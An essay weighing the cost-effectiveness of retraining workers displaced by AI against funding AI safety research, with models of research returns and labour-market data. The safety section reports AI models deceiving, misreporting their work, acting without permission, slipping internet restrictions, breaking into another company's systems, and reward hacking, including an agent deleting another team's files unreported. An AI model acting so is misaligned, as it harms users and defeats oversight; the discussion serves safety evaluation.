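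Such payments can be compared with courses using the marginal value of public funds. The clerk who moves from a $60,000 job to a $45,000 one receives $7,500 a year for two years. If the offer doesn't change when she goes back to work, the government spends $15,000 and she is $15,000 better off, a ratio of 1. If it gets her back to work three months sooner, the government recovers about $8,100, assuming she pays a fifth of her wages in tax and would otherwise have drawn $450 a week in unemployment benefits. Its net cost falls to $6,900 and the ratio rises to about 2.2.

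There is a strong argument for wage insurance when nobody knows which courses will work, because it still scores 1 if it changes nobody's behaviour, while a useless course scores close to zero.

Published estimates of what training achieves for the money vary widely. *The Labor Market Returns to Customized Job Training* (Millar, 2025) cites calculations by the economists Nathaniel Hendren and Ben Sprung-Keyser that job training programmes give trainees between $0.44 and $1.48 in benefits per dollar of net government cost. At $0.44, trainees would be better off if the government gave them the money directly. Katz and colleagues cite a figure of $1.52 from the same two economists for Project Quest, based on nine years of earnings.

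Millar's own estimate of the ratio of benefits to net government cost is infinite for courses that employers in Tennessee design for their staff. Regional boards there award training grants largely on a first-come, first-served basis, so some firms miss out for reasons unrelated to their plans. Millar compares trained workers with similar workers at firms that applied and got nothing, and finds that a course of about four months raises pay by $406 a quarter, or 3%, over five years. The higher pay covers the cost of the courses within a year, which implies that they cost at most about $1,600 a person. The ratio is infinite because the extra tax collected over five years exceeds that cost, which leaves the government with a net cost of zero or less.

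Although the ratio is infinite, the gain is only about $8,000 before tax over five years. That is a good return on $1,600, but it doesn't transform anyone's life. Tennessee doesn't tax wages, so the state pays for the training while the federal government gets the revenue. A foundation would also pay without getting the revenue. These workers already had jobs, unlike workers displaced by AI.

Courses like this might still prevent some layoffs. Harvard Gazette (2025) mentions a New York Fed survey in which many firms that adopted AI were retraining their staff instead of laying them off. But if firms already do this, part of any subsidy pays for training that would have happened without it. Millar finds the largest dollar gains at wholesalers and above-average gains at firms with fewer than 50 employees. Small firms are also the least likely to run courses on their own.

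A similar calculation for Year Up assumes that a quarter of the $38,484 in extra earnings goes to the government through tax and lower benefits, leaving trainees about $28,900. If the government pays the $23,135 cost, it gets about $9,600 back, and the ratio of trainees' gains to net cost is about 2.1. If a foundation pays, it gets nothing back, and trainees gain only about $1.25 per dollar spent. These calculations ignore discounting, any gains after year five and any losses to other job seekers.

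### Retraining people whose jobs are exposed to AI

Work Shift reports that more support for retraining is one of the most popular responses to AI job losses with economists, AI experts and the public. But all the trials described so far enrolled their participants long before ChatGPT was released. Two recent papers that use WIOA records come closer to testing whether retraining helps workers displaced by AI, and their findings appear to conflict.

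Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, reach the more hopeful result. In the revised version of their paper, which covers 1.9 million spells of training from 2012 to 2024, they match people who trained with similar people who got only job-search help. For trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI, the gain rose from roughly $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to nearly $3,000 by 2022 to 2024. Most of the increase came from people moving into less exposed occupations. A smaller part came from programmes that teach skills useful alongside AI. (The first version, from August 2025, gave a single average of $1,470, which still turns up in discussions of the paper.)

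A gain of nearly $3,000 a quarter is almost $12,000 a year, for people who had been earning about $40,000. That would make ordinary federal vouchers about as effective as the best sectoral programmes, which is a reason to doubt the estimate. Even the earlier figure of $1,000 a quarter is hard to reconcile with the WIA trial, which found no gain from adding training money to counselling.

Some of the gap probably comes from self-selection. In the August version, Hyman and colleagues argue that entry is partly a matter of chance because caseworkers help decide who trains. But caseworkers may well choose the people they expect to succeed. The August analysis also includes only people with earnings in all six quarters around the course, so it measures pay only among those who found work again.

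Jacobs, who works at Google DeepMind and Oxford, and Canedy, of the Forecasting Research Institute, are more pessimistic. They analysed 23 million WIOA records and scored each person on an index from −1 to 1. Half the score depends on the change in pay, and half on whether the new job involves less routine work, the kind that earlier waves of computerisation tended to automate. The typical score was close to zero. About 27% of people returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry.

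Of the 23 million records, only about 5% involve formal training, because most participants came for job-search help. Only about 1% list the participant's occupation both before and after the program, and both are required to calculate the index. The headline finding is therefore mainly about people who never retrained, in places that keep unusually good records.

Among those who trained, 39% moved to work with fewer routine mental tasks and 29% to work with fewer routine manual ones, compared with about 22% of people without training. Jacobs and Canedy call the increase slight. For mental tasks, the trainees' rate was nearly double, though most trainees still ended up in work at least as routine as before.

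The two papers can both be right because they measure different things, and routine work isn't the same as work exposed to AI. A cashier who becomes a junior copywriter, for example, leaves routine work for a job closer to what language models do well. The papers' averages also cover different people. If most WIOA participants go back to what they did before, and a minority of trainees switch to safer and better-paid work, Jacobs and Canedy will find little movement overall while Hyman and colleagues find a large average gain among trainees.

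The results also depend on timing. Hyman and colleagues find the largest gains in the tight labour market after the pandemic, when employers were hiring people they would normally have passed over. Jacobs and Canedy's index falls in 2022 and 2023, but it compares people's pay with their own past pay after adjusting for inflation, which was high in those years. A trainee whose pay rose by less than prices would score badly on the index even if she did much better than a similar person who didn't train.

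One conflict remains, because trainees lose their advantage and score very slightly lower when Jacobs and Canedy match them with similar people who didn't train. The routine-work half of their index may explain this, or the matches may be poor, since 62% of the matched controls were repeats, and they urge caution about the result. Apprentices still scored higher after matching, though in a much smaller sample, which fits the wider pattern that training works best when an employer has a stake in it. Only a randomised trial of people leaving AI-exposed jobs now would settle how much retraining helps them.

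### If AI learns the new job too

The best evidence on sectoral training comes largely from IT programs, though Year Up also trains people for finance. Both fields involve the kinds of mental tasks that measures of AI exposure rate as exposed. People who enrolled at Per Scholas around 2012 entered a market where demand for technicians was growing every year, and the next class may not. Per Scholas produced large gains both when it taught computer repair and refurbishment in the early 2000s and after it moved to broader IT skills in the 2010s, but it had years to make that change.

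One useful test of a course is how long it takes to pay for itself. By J-PAL's figures, Year Up raises earnings by about $7,700 a year and needs three years to cover its cost. If AI takes over the new job after two years, each dollar spent has produced only 67 cents of added earnings. Per Scholas raises earnings by about $5,700 a year on average and cost $4,459, so it probably breaks even within two years despite the slow start while people are in class. Project Quest's gains arrive so late that Katz and colleagues expect them to cover the costs only by year nine. The faster AI improves, the more a funder should prefer short courses that lead straight to a job.

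Many WIOA trainees move into work that a chatbot can't do. The most common destination is heavy truck driving, at 16%, followed by registered nursing and practical nursing. Driving is an obvious candidate for automation by another kind of AI. Nursing looks safer, but a former payroll clerk can't become a registered nurse in four months, and Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40% of participants end up in low-paid support jobs such as nursing assistant. If many office workers seek jobs in the same few safe occupations, the competition will put downward pressure on pay there, even if no machine can do the work.

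A weak labour market would make all this harder, although the evidence is mixed. A review of more than 200 evaluations, cited by Hyman and colleagues, suggests that such programmes work better when jobs are scarce, but their own data suggest the opposite. The French trial offers a possible explanation for the review's finding. When jobs are scarce, a trained applicant may get the only vacancy instead of an untrained one, so the course looks very effective even though the same number of people are in work.

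Wage insurance is more reliable because nobody has to guess which occupation will last. The clerk can take whatever job she finds, and a scheme could cover her again if she loses that one. But it pays nothing to someone who can't find work. Jacobs and Canedy suggest finding out which people would gain more from direct income transfers, or from programmes that don't depend on a job being available at the end.

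## What safety research achieves for the money

A training course directly reaches the people it is meant to help, but a grant for safety research has to work through a chain of steps before it makes anyone safer:

1. The money pays for researchers and computing power.
2. The researchers produce a result, such as a test that catches deception or a training method that reduces it.
3. A company that builds advanced AI, or a regulator, acts on the result.
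4. The company's systems behave better, or it holds back a system that doesn't.
5. The chance of catastrophe falls.

Anyone can check whether a grant produced research. Between 2021 and 2023, for example, Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research about $25 million, and by 2023 Redwood had a detailed agenda for AI control, which means limiting the damage a system can do even if it has bad aims. Companies also acted on safety results in 2026. But nobody has observed a fall in the chance of catastrophe, so every estimate of what a grant achieves has to assume how large that fall is.

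### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT in October 2026 but scrapped the release in September after the model fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

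Other findings have changed what companies do before release. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions. According to the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and planned to let the outside evaluator METR review its incidents.

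Cancelling a release removes only some of the danger, since the company still has the model. Mint points out that many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release. In one of them, hundreds of agents working on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI also said it would turn to future models, which it expects to be even more capable. By the start of December, outsiders were already testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

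The GPT-6.1 Astra episode shows that a test can stop a release. But OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, so a donor can count the episode as evidence that grants work only if outside research shaped the tests.

### What cheating rates say about catastrophe

GPT-6.2 Astra did well in tests that Gray Swan, a security startup, published in December 2026. The tests measure reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and filed no report.

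GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A gap that wide between models available at the same time suggests that capable AI need not cheat often. The seven models that cheated least came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and better safety research may be the reason. But stronger models may also cheat less because they can do the job honestly, and the tests can't distinguish between the two explanations.

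Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Some experimental evidence supports this view. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on tasks Anthropic uses to train its products. When models learned to cheat on those tasks, severe misalignment could follow. Anthropic found a similar pattern in August 2026, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

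Stopping models from learning to cheat may therefore prevent something worse. But a model with a low cheating rate isn't necessarily safe, because it could recognise tests and behave well only during them. No one knows how much the chance of catastrophe falls when the cheating rate drops from 60% to 1%. An agent with a cheating rate of 0.8% would still cheat in 8,000 of a million situations as tempting as Gray Swan's.

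### What companies would have paid for anyway

Companies have commercial reasons to fix many AI safety problems. A customer whose AI agent deletes a colleague's files will look for a different one. There is even a market for independent testing, and by one count investors have put about $268 million into safety startups. Work that makes AI products more reliable will probably happen without donations, though perhaps later.

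It is hard to say how much safety research companies would do on their own. The economist Li Gan collects some clues in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). In one week of 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing for safety. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years, but it disbanded the team responsible ten months after the announcement. A donor who stays out of an area because a company has promised to cover it is therefore taking a risk.

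Donations probably add most where companies have least to gain, such as theory with no use in a product, or outside evaluators who may publish bad news. But it is hard to divide credit between donors and companies. Nearly everyone who wrote the paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues worked at Anthropic, but one came from Redwood, which is funded largely by grants. If Anthropic would have reached the same result six months later without help, the grants brought the result forward by six months. That could matter a great deal if dangerous systems arrive in that time, and hardly at all if they are ten years away.

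### Returns per doubling

Any estimate of what safety funding achieves depends on an assumption about how much research lowers the risk. A student who built a public calculator to decide whether to become a safety researcher assumed that each doubling of cumulative research cuts the risk by 5% of its current level. The student took the 5% from the low end of a range that a forum commenter suggested, and says that nobody has measured the effect.

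With R₀ as the starting risk and E as cumulative research relative to today, the assumption is

R = R₀ × 0.95^(log₂ E)

For small changes, 1% more research lowers the risk by about 0.074% of its size. (Jones's rough estimate assumed 0.01% for 1% more spending, so the calculator is about seven times as hopeful.) The student's own career then works out as follows:

- She has 3.6 working years before very advanced AI arrives. Beginners produce less than experienced researchers, so these count as 1.7 years of average work.
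- The field's total is about 15,000 such years, so she adds 0.011% to it.
- The risk falls by 0.00084% of its size. The calculator's default risk is 0.75%, so the fall is about 6 in 100 million.
- With a 30% chance that nobody equally good would have taken the job, the expected fall is 1.9 in 100 million.
- Multiplied by the eight billion people alive today, that is about 150 lives.

If a grant of $200,000 a year covered a junior safety researcher's salary and computing, each life saved would cost about $4,800. GiveWell's top charities save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500. On these assumptions, and counting only people alive now, funding her does about as much good per dollar as funding a malaria charity.

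The calculator also counts future people, about 90 billion lives in all, and estimates that her career is worth $13.6 million in donations to GiveWell's charities. Its listed inputs give only about half that, so it seems to include a factor of two that its description leaves out. This discrepancy matters much less than the 5% assumption. The student notes that the whole field could be lowering the risk by 0.03 or 3 percentage points, depending almost entirely on that assumption.

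Oddly, the formula also implies that a field growing from one researcher-year to 15,000, which is almost 14 doublings, would have halved the risk along the way. Some early work may have been that valuable, but nobody has shown that it was.

### Counting researcher-years

Programmes that recruit and train safety researchers contribute to safety less directly than the research itself. One published set of models measures their effect in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year's work by a research scientist of standard ability on a standard topic, which is how to make AI systems robust against deliberate attacks. A year counts for less if a student does the work, and for more if the topic is more relevant. The models estimate how many more of these years there will be with a programme than without it, and divide that number by the programme's cost.

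| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a fellowship for teenagers | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Safety workshop at a large AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

By these estimates, the social event adds a year of research for every $35 spent, which makes it about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the fellowship. That rate would not hold for a hundred more events, because the same few thousand people would come to each. If it did, the events would double the field's 15,000 years of research for about half a million dollars. The model may therefore be roughly right about one event but useless for predicting the effect of many more.

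None of these figures measures risk, so a donor needs something like the 5% assumption to convert researcher-years into lives saved. The student group's 50 researcher-years would add 0.33% to the field, which under that assumption would cut the risk by about 0.025% of its current level. If the risk is 0.75%, that would save about 15,000 of the people alive today in expectation, at $24 each. The student group would then be well over a hundred times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities, even with a catastrophe risk below 1%.

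I don't think anyone should believe the $24.

The calculation counts a year of work that a party or a student group might inspire years later as equal to a year of funded work today. Any overestimate in one model also multiplies any overestimate in the other. The models assign no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, although some of them may decide whether a company adopts a safety method.

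### Returns during the final stretch

Gan takes a different approach and asks what a company's own safety research is worth while AI is improving fastest. The scenario covers 18 months, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. The hazard, meaning the chance per month of losing control of AI for good, is

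hazard = (danger of running the current system + danger of moving to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

Each month of research adds to the stock of safety knowledge, S, and so removes a fixed share of all later hazard. When 5% of computing goes to safety, that share is 8.3%.

Gan derives the 8.3% monthly rate from the judgement of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. In the group's worked example, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and about 40% if governments cap the risk each company may take. Gan treats the cap as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues, and solves for the monthly rate that lowers the chance from 75% to 40%. Those chances correspond to total hazards of 1.386 and 0.511. Twelve months at 8.3% reduce the hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, and another 0.018 builds up during the pause, which brings the total to 0.511.

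More computing helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the learning comes from systems already in use and needs no dedicated computing, while the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing dedicated to it.

| Share of computing on safety | Speed of learning | Later hazard removed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 8.3% |
| 10% | 1.21 | 9.9% |
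| 20% | 1.50 | 12.1% |
| 100% | 2.74 | 21.0% |

Even so, extra safety work could greatly reduce the chance of catastrophe. If customers gave up 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, the company could raise the safety share from 5% to about 15%. If it does more of the extra work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower.

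These returns are far higher than the student's. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at one company removes about 64% of the later hazard. At the student's 5% per doubling, the same reduction would take 20 doublings, or more than a million times all the research done so far. Part of the gap is reasonable, since Gan's researchers have far better AI to study and to help them, and the student deliberately chose cautious numbers. But the size of the gap mostly shows that there is little evidence to constrain either figure.

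A second paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), explains why the uncertainty matters. In its example, a regulator promises to keep the hazard below about 5% a month and to delay AI by no more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would be 57 times too dangerous. Closing that gap would take at least 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to safety research, and the regulator has 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% (17.2 ÷ 30) as productive as the paper's fitted value, no policy can keep both promises.

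Studies that measure how well safety research works could be among the better things to fund, though it is not obvious how to run one. Gan studies a policy that puts all computing into safety first and then resumes development. If the regulator knows only that the productivity of safety research is at least 69% of the fitted value, customers have to lose 13% of five years' services for the policy to work. If productivity is known to equal the fitted value, that share falls to 4.1%.

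### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

GiveWell can compare charities because trials have counted how many children die with and without malaria nets, but safety research has no comparable count. *GiveWell for AI safety* describes one attempt to publish similar evaluations, which looked at what additional donations would do for safety nonprofits. The more than 50 nonprofits were too many to cover at once, and even sorting them into technical and policy groups didn't seem natural.

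Large donors can get private advice from organizations such as Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety and uses cost-effectiveness estimates in its work. Smaller donors have no public ranking to consult.

Some critics also doubt the judgment of professional safety grantmakers. A funder trying to eradicate malaria can see whether cases fall where the money went and learn from mistakes, while safety grantmakers mostly see papers and new organisations. One critic argues that few safety grantmakers have worked in mainstream grantmaking, so they rely on methods they invented or picked up from each other, and that they have no outcomes to check those methods against.

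People who make rough estimates reply that a donor who refuses to write down numbers is still guessing, only less openly. Written guesses can also be corrected. One researcher published a cost-effectiveness estimate for a test of how AI systems treat animals, using inputs the researcher called extremely made-up. Someone who knew the project replied that it had cost about a tenth of the assumed amount, which made it look about ten times as cost-effective.

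The reply is strongest for choices within AI safety. A donor comparing two programmes that train safety researchers doesn't need to know how much a researcher-year lowers the risk, because that figure is the same for both. She does need it to compare safety research with retraining displaced workers, and the result then depends on the least certain number in the calculation.

### Whether safety research speeds up AI

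Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is the best example of a company adopting safety research, and also the one that worries critics most. Safety researchers helped to develop it, and as it became standard, the number of papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. It also made chatbots much easier to sell, which brought more money into the race to build stronger ones. Safety grants can also add money to that race. Open Philanthropy's largest safety grant in 2017, by far, was $30 million to OpenAI.

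Estimates of the value of safety research can include the risk that it does harm. One model of a small alignment project assumes a 96.4% chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 30% chance that it is bad. If good and bad effects are the same size, the expected benefit is 40% of what it would be if every effect were good. If bad effects are about 2.3 times as large as good ones, the expected benefit is zero.

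Gan's scenario gives a rough estimate of how much speeding up AI would matter. In it, shifting computing power to safety research removes 25% more hazard when the power comes from capability research than when it comes from serving customers, because slower progress leaves more time to learn. By this estimate, a safety project that advanced capabilities as much as an equal amount of capability research would lose about a quarter of its benefit. It would do net harm only if it advanced them more than four times as much. Reinforcement learning from human feedback may have been that useful to companies, but most safety research isn't.

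A donor can lower the risk further by choosing work that is hard to turn into a product. Companies are least likely to pay for such work themselves, but it may also be the hardest to get adopted. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that there is a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task gets difficult, so some safety improvements make a product worse.

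### More money than people

Applications to MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, have been growing by 80% a year, but the number of people working in the field has grown by about 25% a year. Coefficient Giving's commitments almost tripled in 2026. If the workforce grew by 25% that year, the money available per researcher more than doubled.

Some of the extra money will raise salaries, which helps if it attracts people from outside the field, but a grant that moves a researcher from Anthropic's safety team to a nonprofit may add nothing. Some of the money will go to projects that funders would have rejected a year earlier. New organisations also need founders, who seem to be scarce. Coefficient Giving has an open call, Project Tailwind, for people to build institutions around critical safety problems "that no one owns".

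Funders are also short of staff. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, Coefficient's technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025 and is recruiting junior grantmakers, whose work may include helping to start organisations. A donor who can find good projects that Coefficient hasn't had time to review may therefore achieve more than one who adds to a fund that already has more money than its staff can allocate.

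Safety research groups can spend money on computing power much faster than on hiring, and Resolution plans to spend part of its grant on computing. But if the square-root rule in Gan's model also holds for nonprofits, four times the computing power only doubles the part of the research that depends on it.

### If AI takes over the research

AI could remove the shortage of people by doing the research itself. In the student's calculator, her career ends when very advanced AI arrives, around 2033 on the default forecast. If a model can soon do in a week what a team now does in a year, much of what grants pay for today will look expensive, and a donor might achieve more by saving the money and buying computing later.

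In models of training programmes, the value of recruiting students depends heavily on how delay affects the value of research. The default is to discount research by 20% for each year of delay, partly because early researchers can shape a young field. At that rate, a year of research now is worth six years of research done eight years from now, about when a new student might finish a doctorate. If each year's delay instead makes research 20% more valuable, because better AI systems will be available to study, a year of research now is worth 0.23 of a year then. Recruiting students is 26 times more valuable under the second assumption than under the first.

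In Gan's scenario, later research may be more productive, but it leaves earlier systems unprotected. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three of the scenario's 18 months, when AI is improving fastest. Knowledge gained before then protects against all of that danger. A company that waits for better research tools could get them at almost the same time as the danger arrives.

People also need a way to check research done by an AI whose aims they don't yet trust, because a badly aligned model could produce a safety method that looks sound but isn't. Learning to catch such flaws is work to do now, and it becomes more valuable if AI is about to do the rest of the safety research.

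## How large and how near each harm is

The value of either kind of spending depends on how much harm is coming and how soon. Economists can already measure some of the harm to jobs. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, put its members' unemployment rate at 4.9% in July 2026, just above the record low of 4.8% three years earlier, according to GZH's *IA não provoca 'queda generalizada' do emprego, afirma OCDE* (2026). If AI is already seriously harming workers, the affected groups are too small to move that figure.

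### Fewer first jobs

Young office workers are the most likely such group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, and sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would employ about 110 young workers for every 100 they employed in 2022. They employ about 89, a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

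Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed work made up for most of the decline, so the 19% is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. The method can also count the same person twice. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and five move from the first group to the second. Exposed jobs now employ 95 and the others 105, a shortfall of almost 10%, although everyone is still working.

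Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or control for higher interest rates and remote work. It is largest where people use AI to do tasks outright rather than to help with them, as one would expect if AI were the cause. In a longer panel, young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations did 18 percentage points worse than those in the least exposed fifth. But controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves that to 9 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Either something else has hurt the market for graduates, or AI has hurt it by replacing the knowledge that colleges teach. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data.

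### How hiring can fall without unemployment rising

The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people. Since 2022, young workers in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates, either over time or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. They used the monthly American household survey to track people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, they compared the summer of 2026 with the four summers before it.

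Both findings can be true, because hiring can slow without unemployment rising. An accounting firm with 100 junior staff might lose 20 in a normal year and hire 20 more. If it hires only 15, it ends the year with 95 juniors and has dismissed nobody. Of the five people it would have hired, three might find work in another field, one might start a master's degree and one might keep looking. Only the last is unemployed. If staff at other firms are also keeping their jobs, fewer people become unemployed, which can offset the effect of slower hiring on unemployment.

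The official unemployment rate also leaves out people who want a job but haven't looked for one in the past four weeks. When Fairlie and Wu included them, the rate was almost two points higher, but it still didn't rise significantly in 2026.

However, Fairlie and Wu can rule out a sudden jump in 2026 more easily than a slow decline since 2023, because the earlier summers they use for comparison already include much of any damage. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had measured most of the shortfall by July 2025.

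The difference between not being hired and being laid off matters to a funder because most of the help described so far is for people who have lost a job. A graduate who never got a first job usually can't claim unemployment insurance and has no previous salary on which to base wage insurance. Year Up, the training programme for people aged 18 to 24, suits this group better than the federal money for dislocated workers.

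### What European data add

Germany shows a pattern similar to that in the United States. The ifo Institute, an economic research centre in Munich, compared 140 occupations and found that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in those most exposed to AI fell by 14% between mid-2022 and early 2026, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Total employment in those occupations grew by 1.8% over roughly the same period, according to ABC Color's *Los jóvenes, los primeros en notar el impacto de la IA* (2026). The institute estimates that the decline among young workers was about 34,000 jobs larger than expected, according to Infostart's *Gazdaságkutató* (2026).

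Eurofound, a European Union research agency, reached a different conclusion in September 2026, finding that hiring has slowed for everyone. The share of workers aged 15 to 29 who were new to their jobs fell from 17.9% in 2022 to 15.9% in 2025, and the share of those aged 30 to 49 fell from 10.2% to 8.9% (Infobae, 2026). The older group's fall was slightly larger in proportion. In the occupations that use AI most, hiring slowed about equally for both groups.

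The age bands may explain much of the disagreement. Eurofound's young workers include 29-year-olds with several years of office experience. In the American data, the gap for people aged 26 to 30 is only about a quarter as large as for those aged 22 to 25, so combining the two groups would hide most of the gap among the younger one. Age bands don't explain the Norwegian finding as easily. In *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Facius and Iacono used registers that cover Norway's whole population up to March 2025 and found no robust sign that young workers in exposed jobs were losing out.

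Vacancies in France suggest that the problem extends beyond beginners. The credit insurer Coface and a French jobs observatory found that an extra ten percentage points of AI exposure goes with 12.4% lower growth in vacancies since ChatGPT's release, and IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports that posts for experienced people are down about as much as posts for beginners. That doesn't necessarily contradict the American finding that older workers are doing fine. If experienced staff stay where they are, employers advertise fewer senior posts without employing fewer senior people. But fewer openings would still make it harder for a 50-year-old bookkeeper who needs a new job to find one.

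Few employers report cutting staff mainly because of AI. In 2026 the OECD surveyed more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers across 13 countries. Among employers that use AI, 11% had reduced their staff over the past year and 39% had increased it, according to Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru*. Only 9% of those that had cut staff called AI the main reason, or about 1% of all employers using AI. Sostav's *ИИ пока не приводит к массовым увольнениям* reports that employers without AI were about as likely to have cut staff, at 12%. Where AI played a part, 38% of employers had only paused hiring, 28% had only dismissed people and 31% had done both. Nearly half said that staff early in their careers were affected more.

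These are percentages of employers, so they can't show how many jobs have been lost. Managers may also not know what they would have done without AI. Over the coming year, 71% of the employers using AI expect no effect on headcount, and more expect growth than cuts. By contrast, in S&P Global's business survey, expected cuts outweigh expected gains by two points.

An ordinary hiring slowdown could also explain all of this without AI. Young people are usually the first to suffer when hiring slows, as the ECB points out, and their position was worsening before large language models existed (OECD 2026). But an ordinary slowdown wouldn't obviously be concentrated in the jobs that AI can automate. Most likely, AI has reduced entry-level hiring in some office occupations, by an amount nobody can yet estimate precisely, and has not caused mass layoffs.

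### What a lost job costs

The best evidence on what displacement costs workers comes from older layoffs. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) followed American men who lost jobs in mass layoffs after at least three years with their employer. Over the next 20 years, the men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. Much of the loss came from lower pay in later jobs.

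For a payroll clerk earning $60,000, that is $84,000 in a good labour market and $168,000 in a bad one. To get a national total, someone has to guess how many people AI will displace. VietnamPlus' *AI chưa thay thế việc làm nhưng đang định hình lại* (2026) quotes an estimate from Goldman Sachs of 6% to 7% of American workers over ten years. With about 160 million people in work:

- Workers displaced: 6.5% of 160 million, or 10.4 million
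- Loss in a good labour market: 10.4 million × $84,000, or about $870 billion
- Loss in a bad one: 10.4 million × $168,000, or about $1.75 trillion

The lower total is about $87 billion a year, or 0.3% of American GDP. It is probably too high, because many of the 10.4 million people displaced won't have been in their jobs for three years and will have less to lose. It would be too low if whole occupations disappeared and nobody could go back to similar work. Displacement on this scale could also be hard to spot, because American employers lay off or dismiss around 20 million people in an ordinary year and this would add one million.

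Earlier death may be a larger harm to displaced workers than lost pay. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) found that among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania in the 1970s and 1980s, death rates in the year after displacement were 50% to 100% higher than expected. If that increase lasted, a man displaced at 40 would live 1 to 1.5 years less. Valuing a life with 40 years left at $10 million makes each year worth $250,000, so his loss would be $250,000 to $375,000, at least three times the clerk's lost pay in a good labour market. Nobody knows whether office workers today face the same risk as Pennsylvania's factory workers did.

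The young people who are missing out now are more comparable to graduates who start work in a recession. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012), in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*, found that Canadian men who did so earned about 9% less at first. The gap halved within five years and closed within ten. That adds up to a little under half a year's pay, or about $22,500 for someone on $50,000. If each of ifo's 34,000 missing young Germans lost that much, the total would be about $765 million. Someone who can't get into an occupation at all may lose more, since the 9% average includes graduates who found good jobs. Even so, the harm that economists can see today is far smaller than that in Goldman's forecast.

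### Estimates of catastrophe

There are no payroll records for catastrophe. All the estimates are opinions, and they differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

The medians of 5% and 10% that Jones cites come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), a late-2023 survey that gave different respondents different wordings of the question. The 5% is the estimated chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the 10% is the estimated chance that this happens through a failure to control AI. Failing to control AI is only one way it could happen, so the second number should not be higher. Respondents who had thought the question through would probably have been less affected by the wording.

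*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about world events, spent months trying to persuade each other but remained far apart. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes a later project that brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. After weeks of discussion, neither side had changed its views much.

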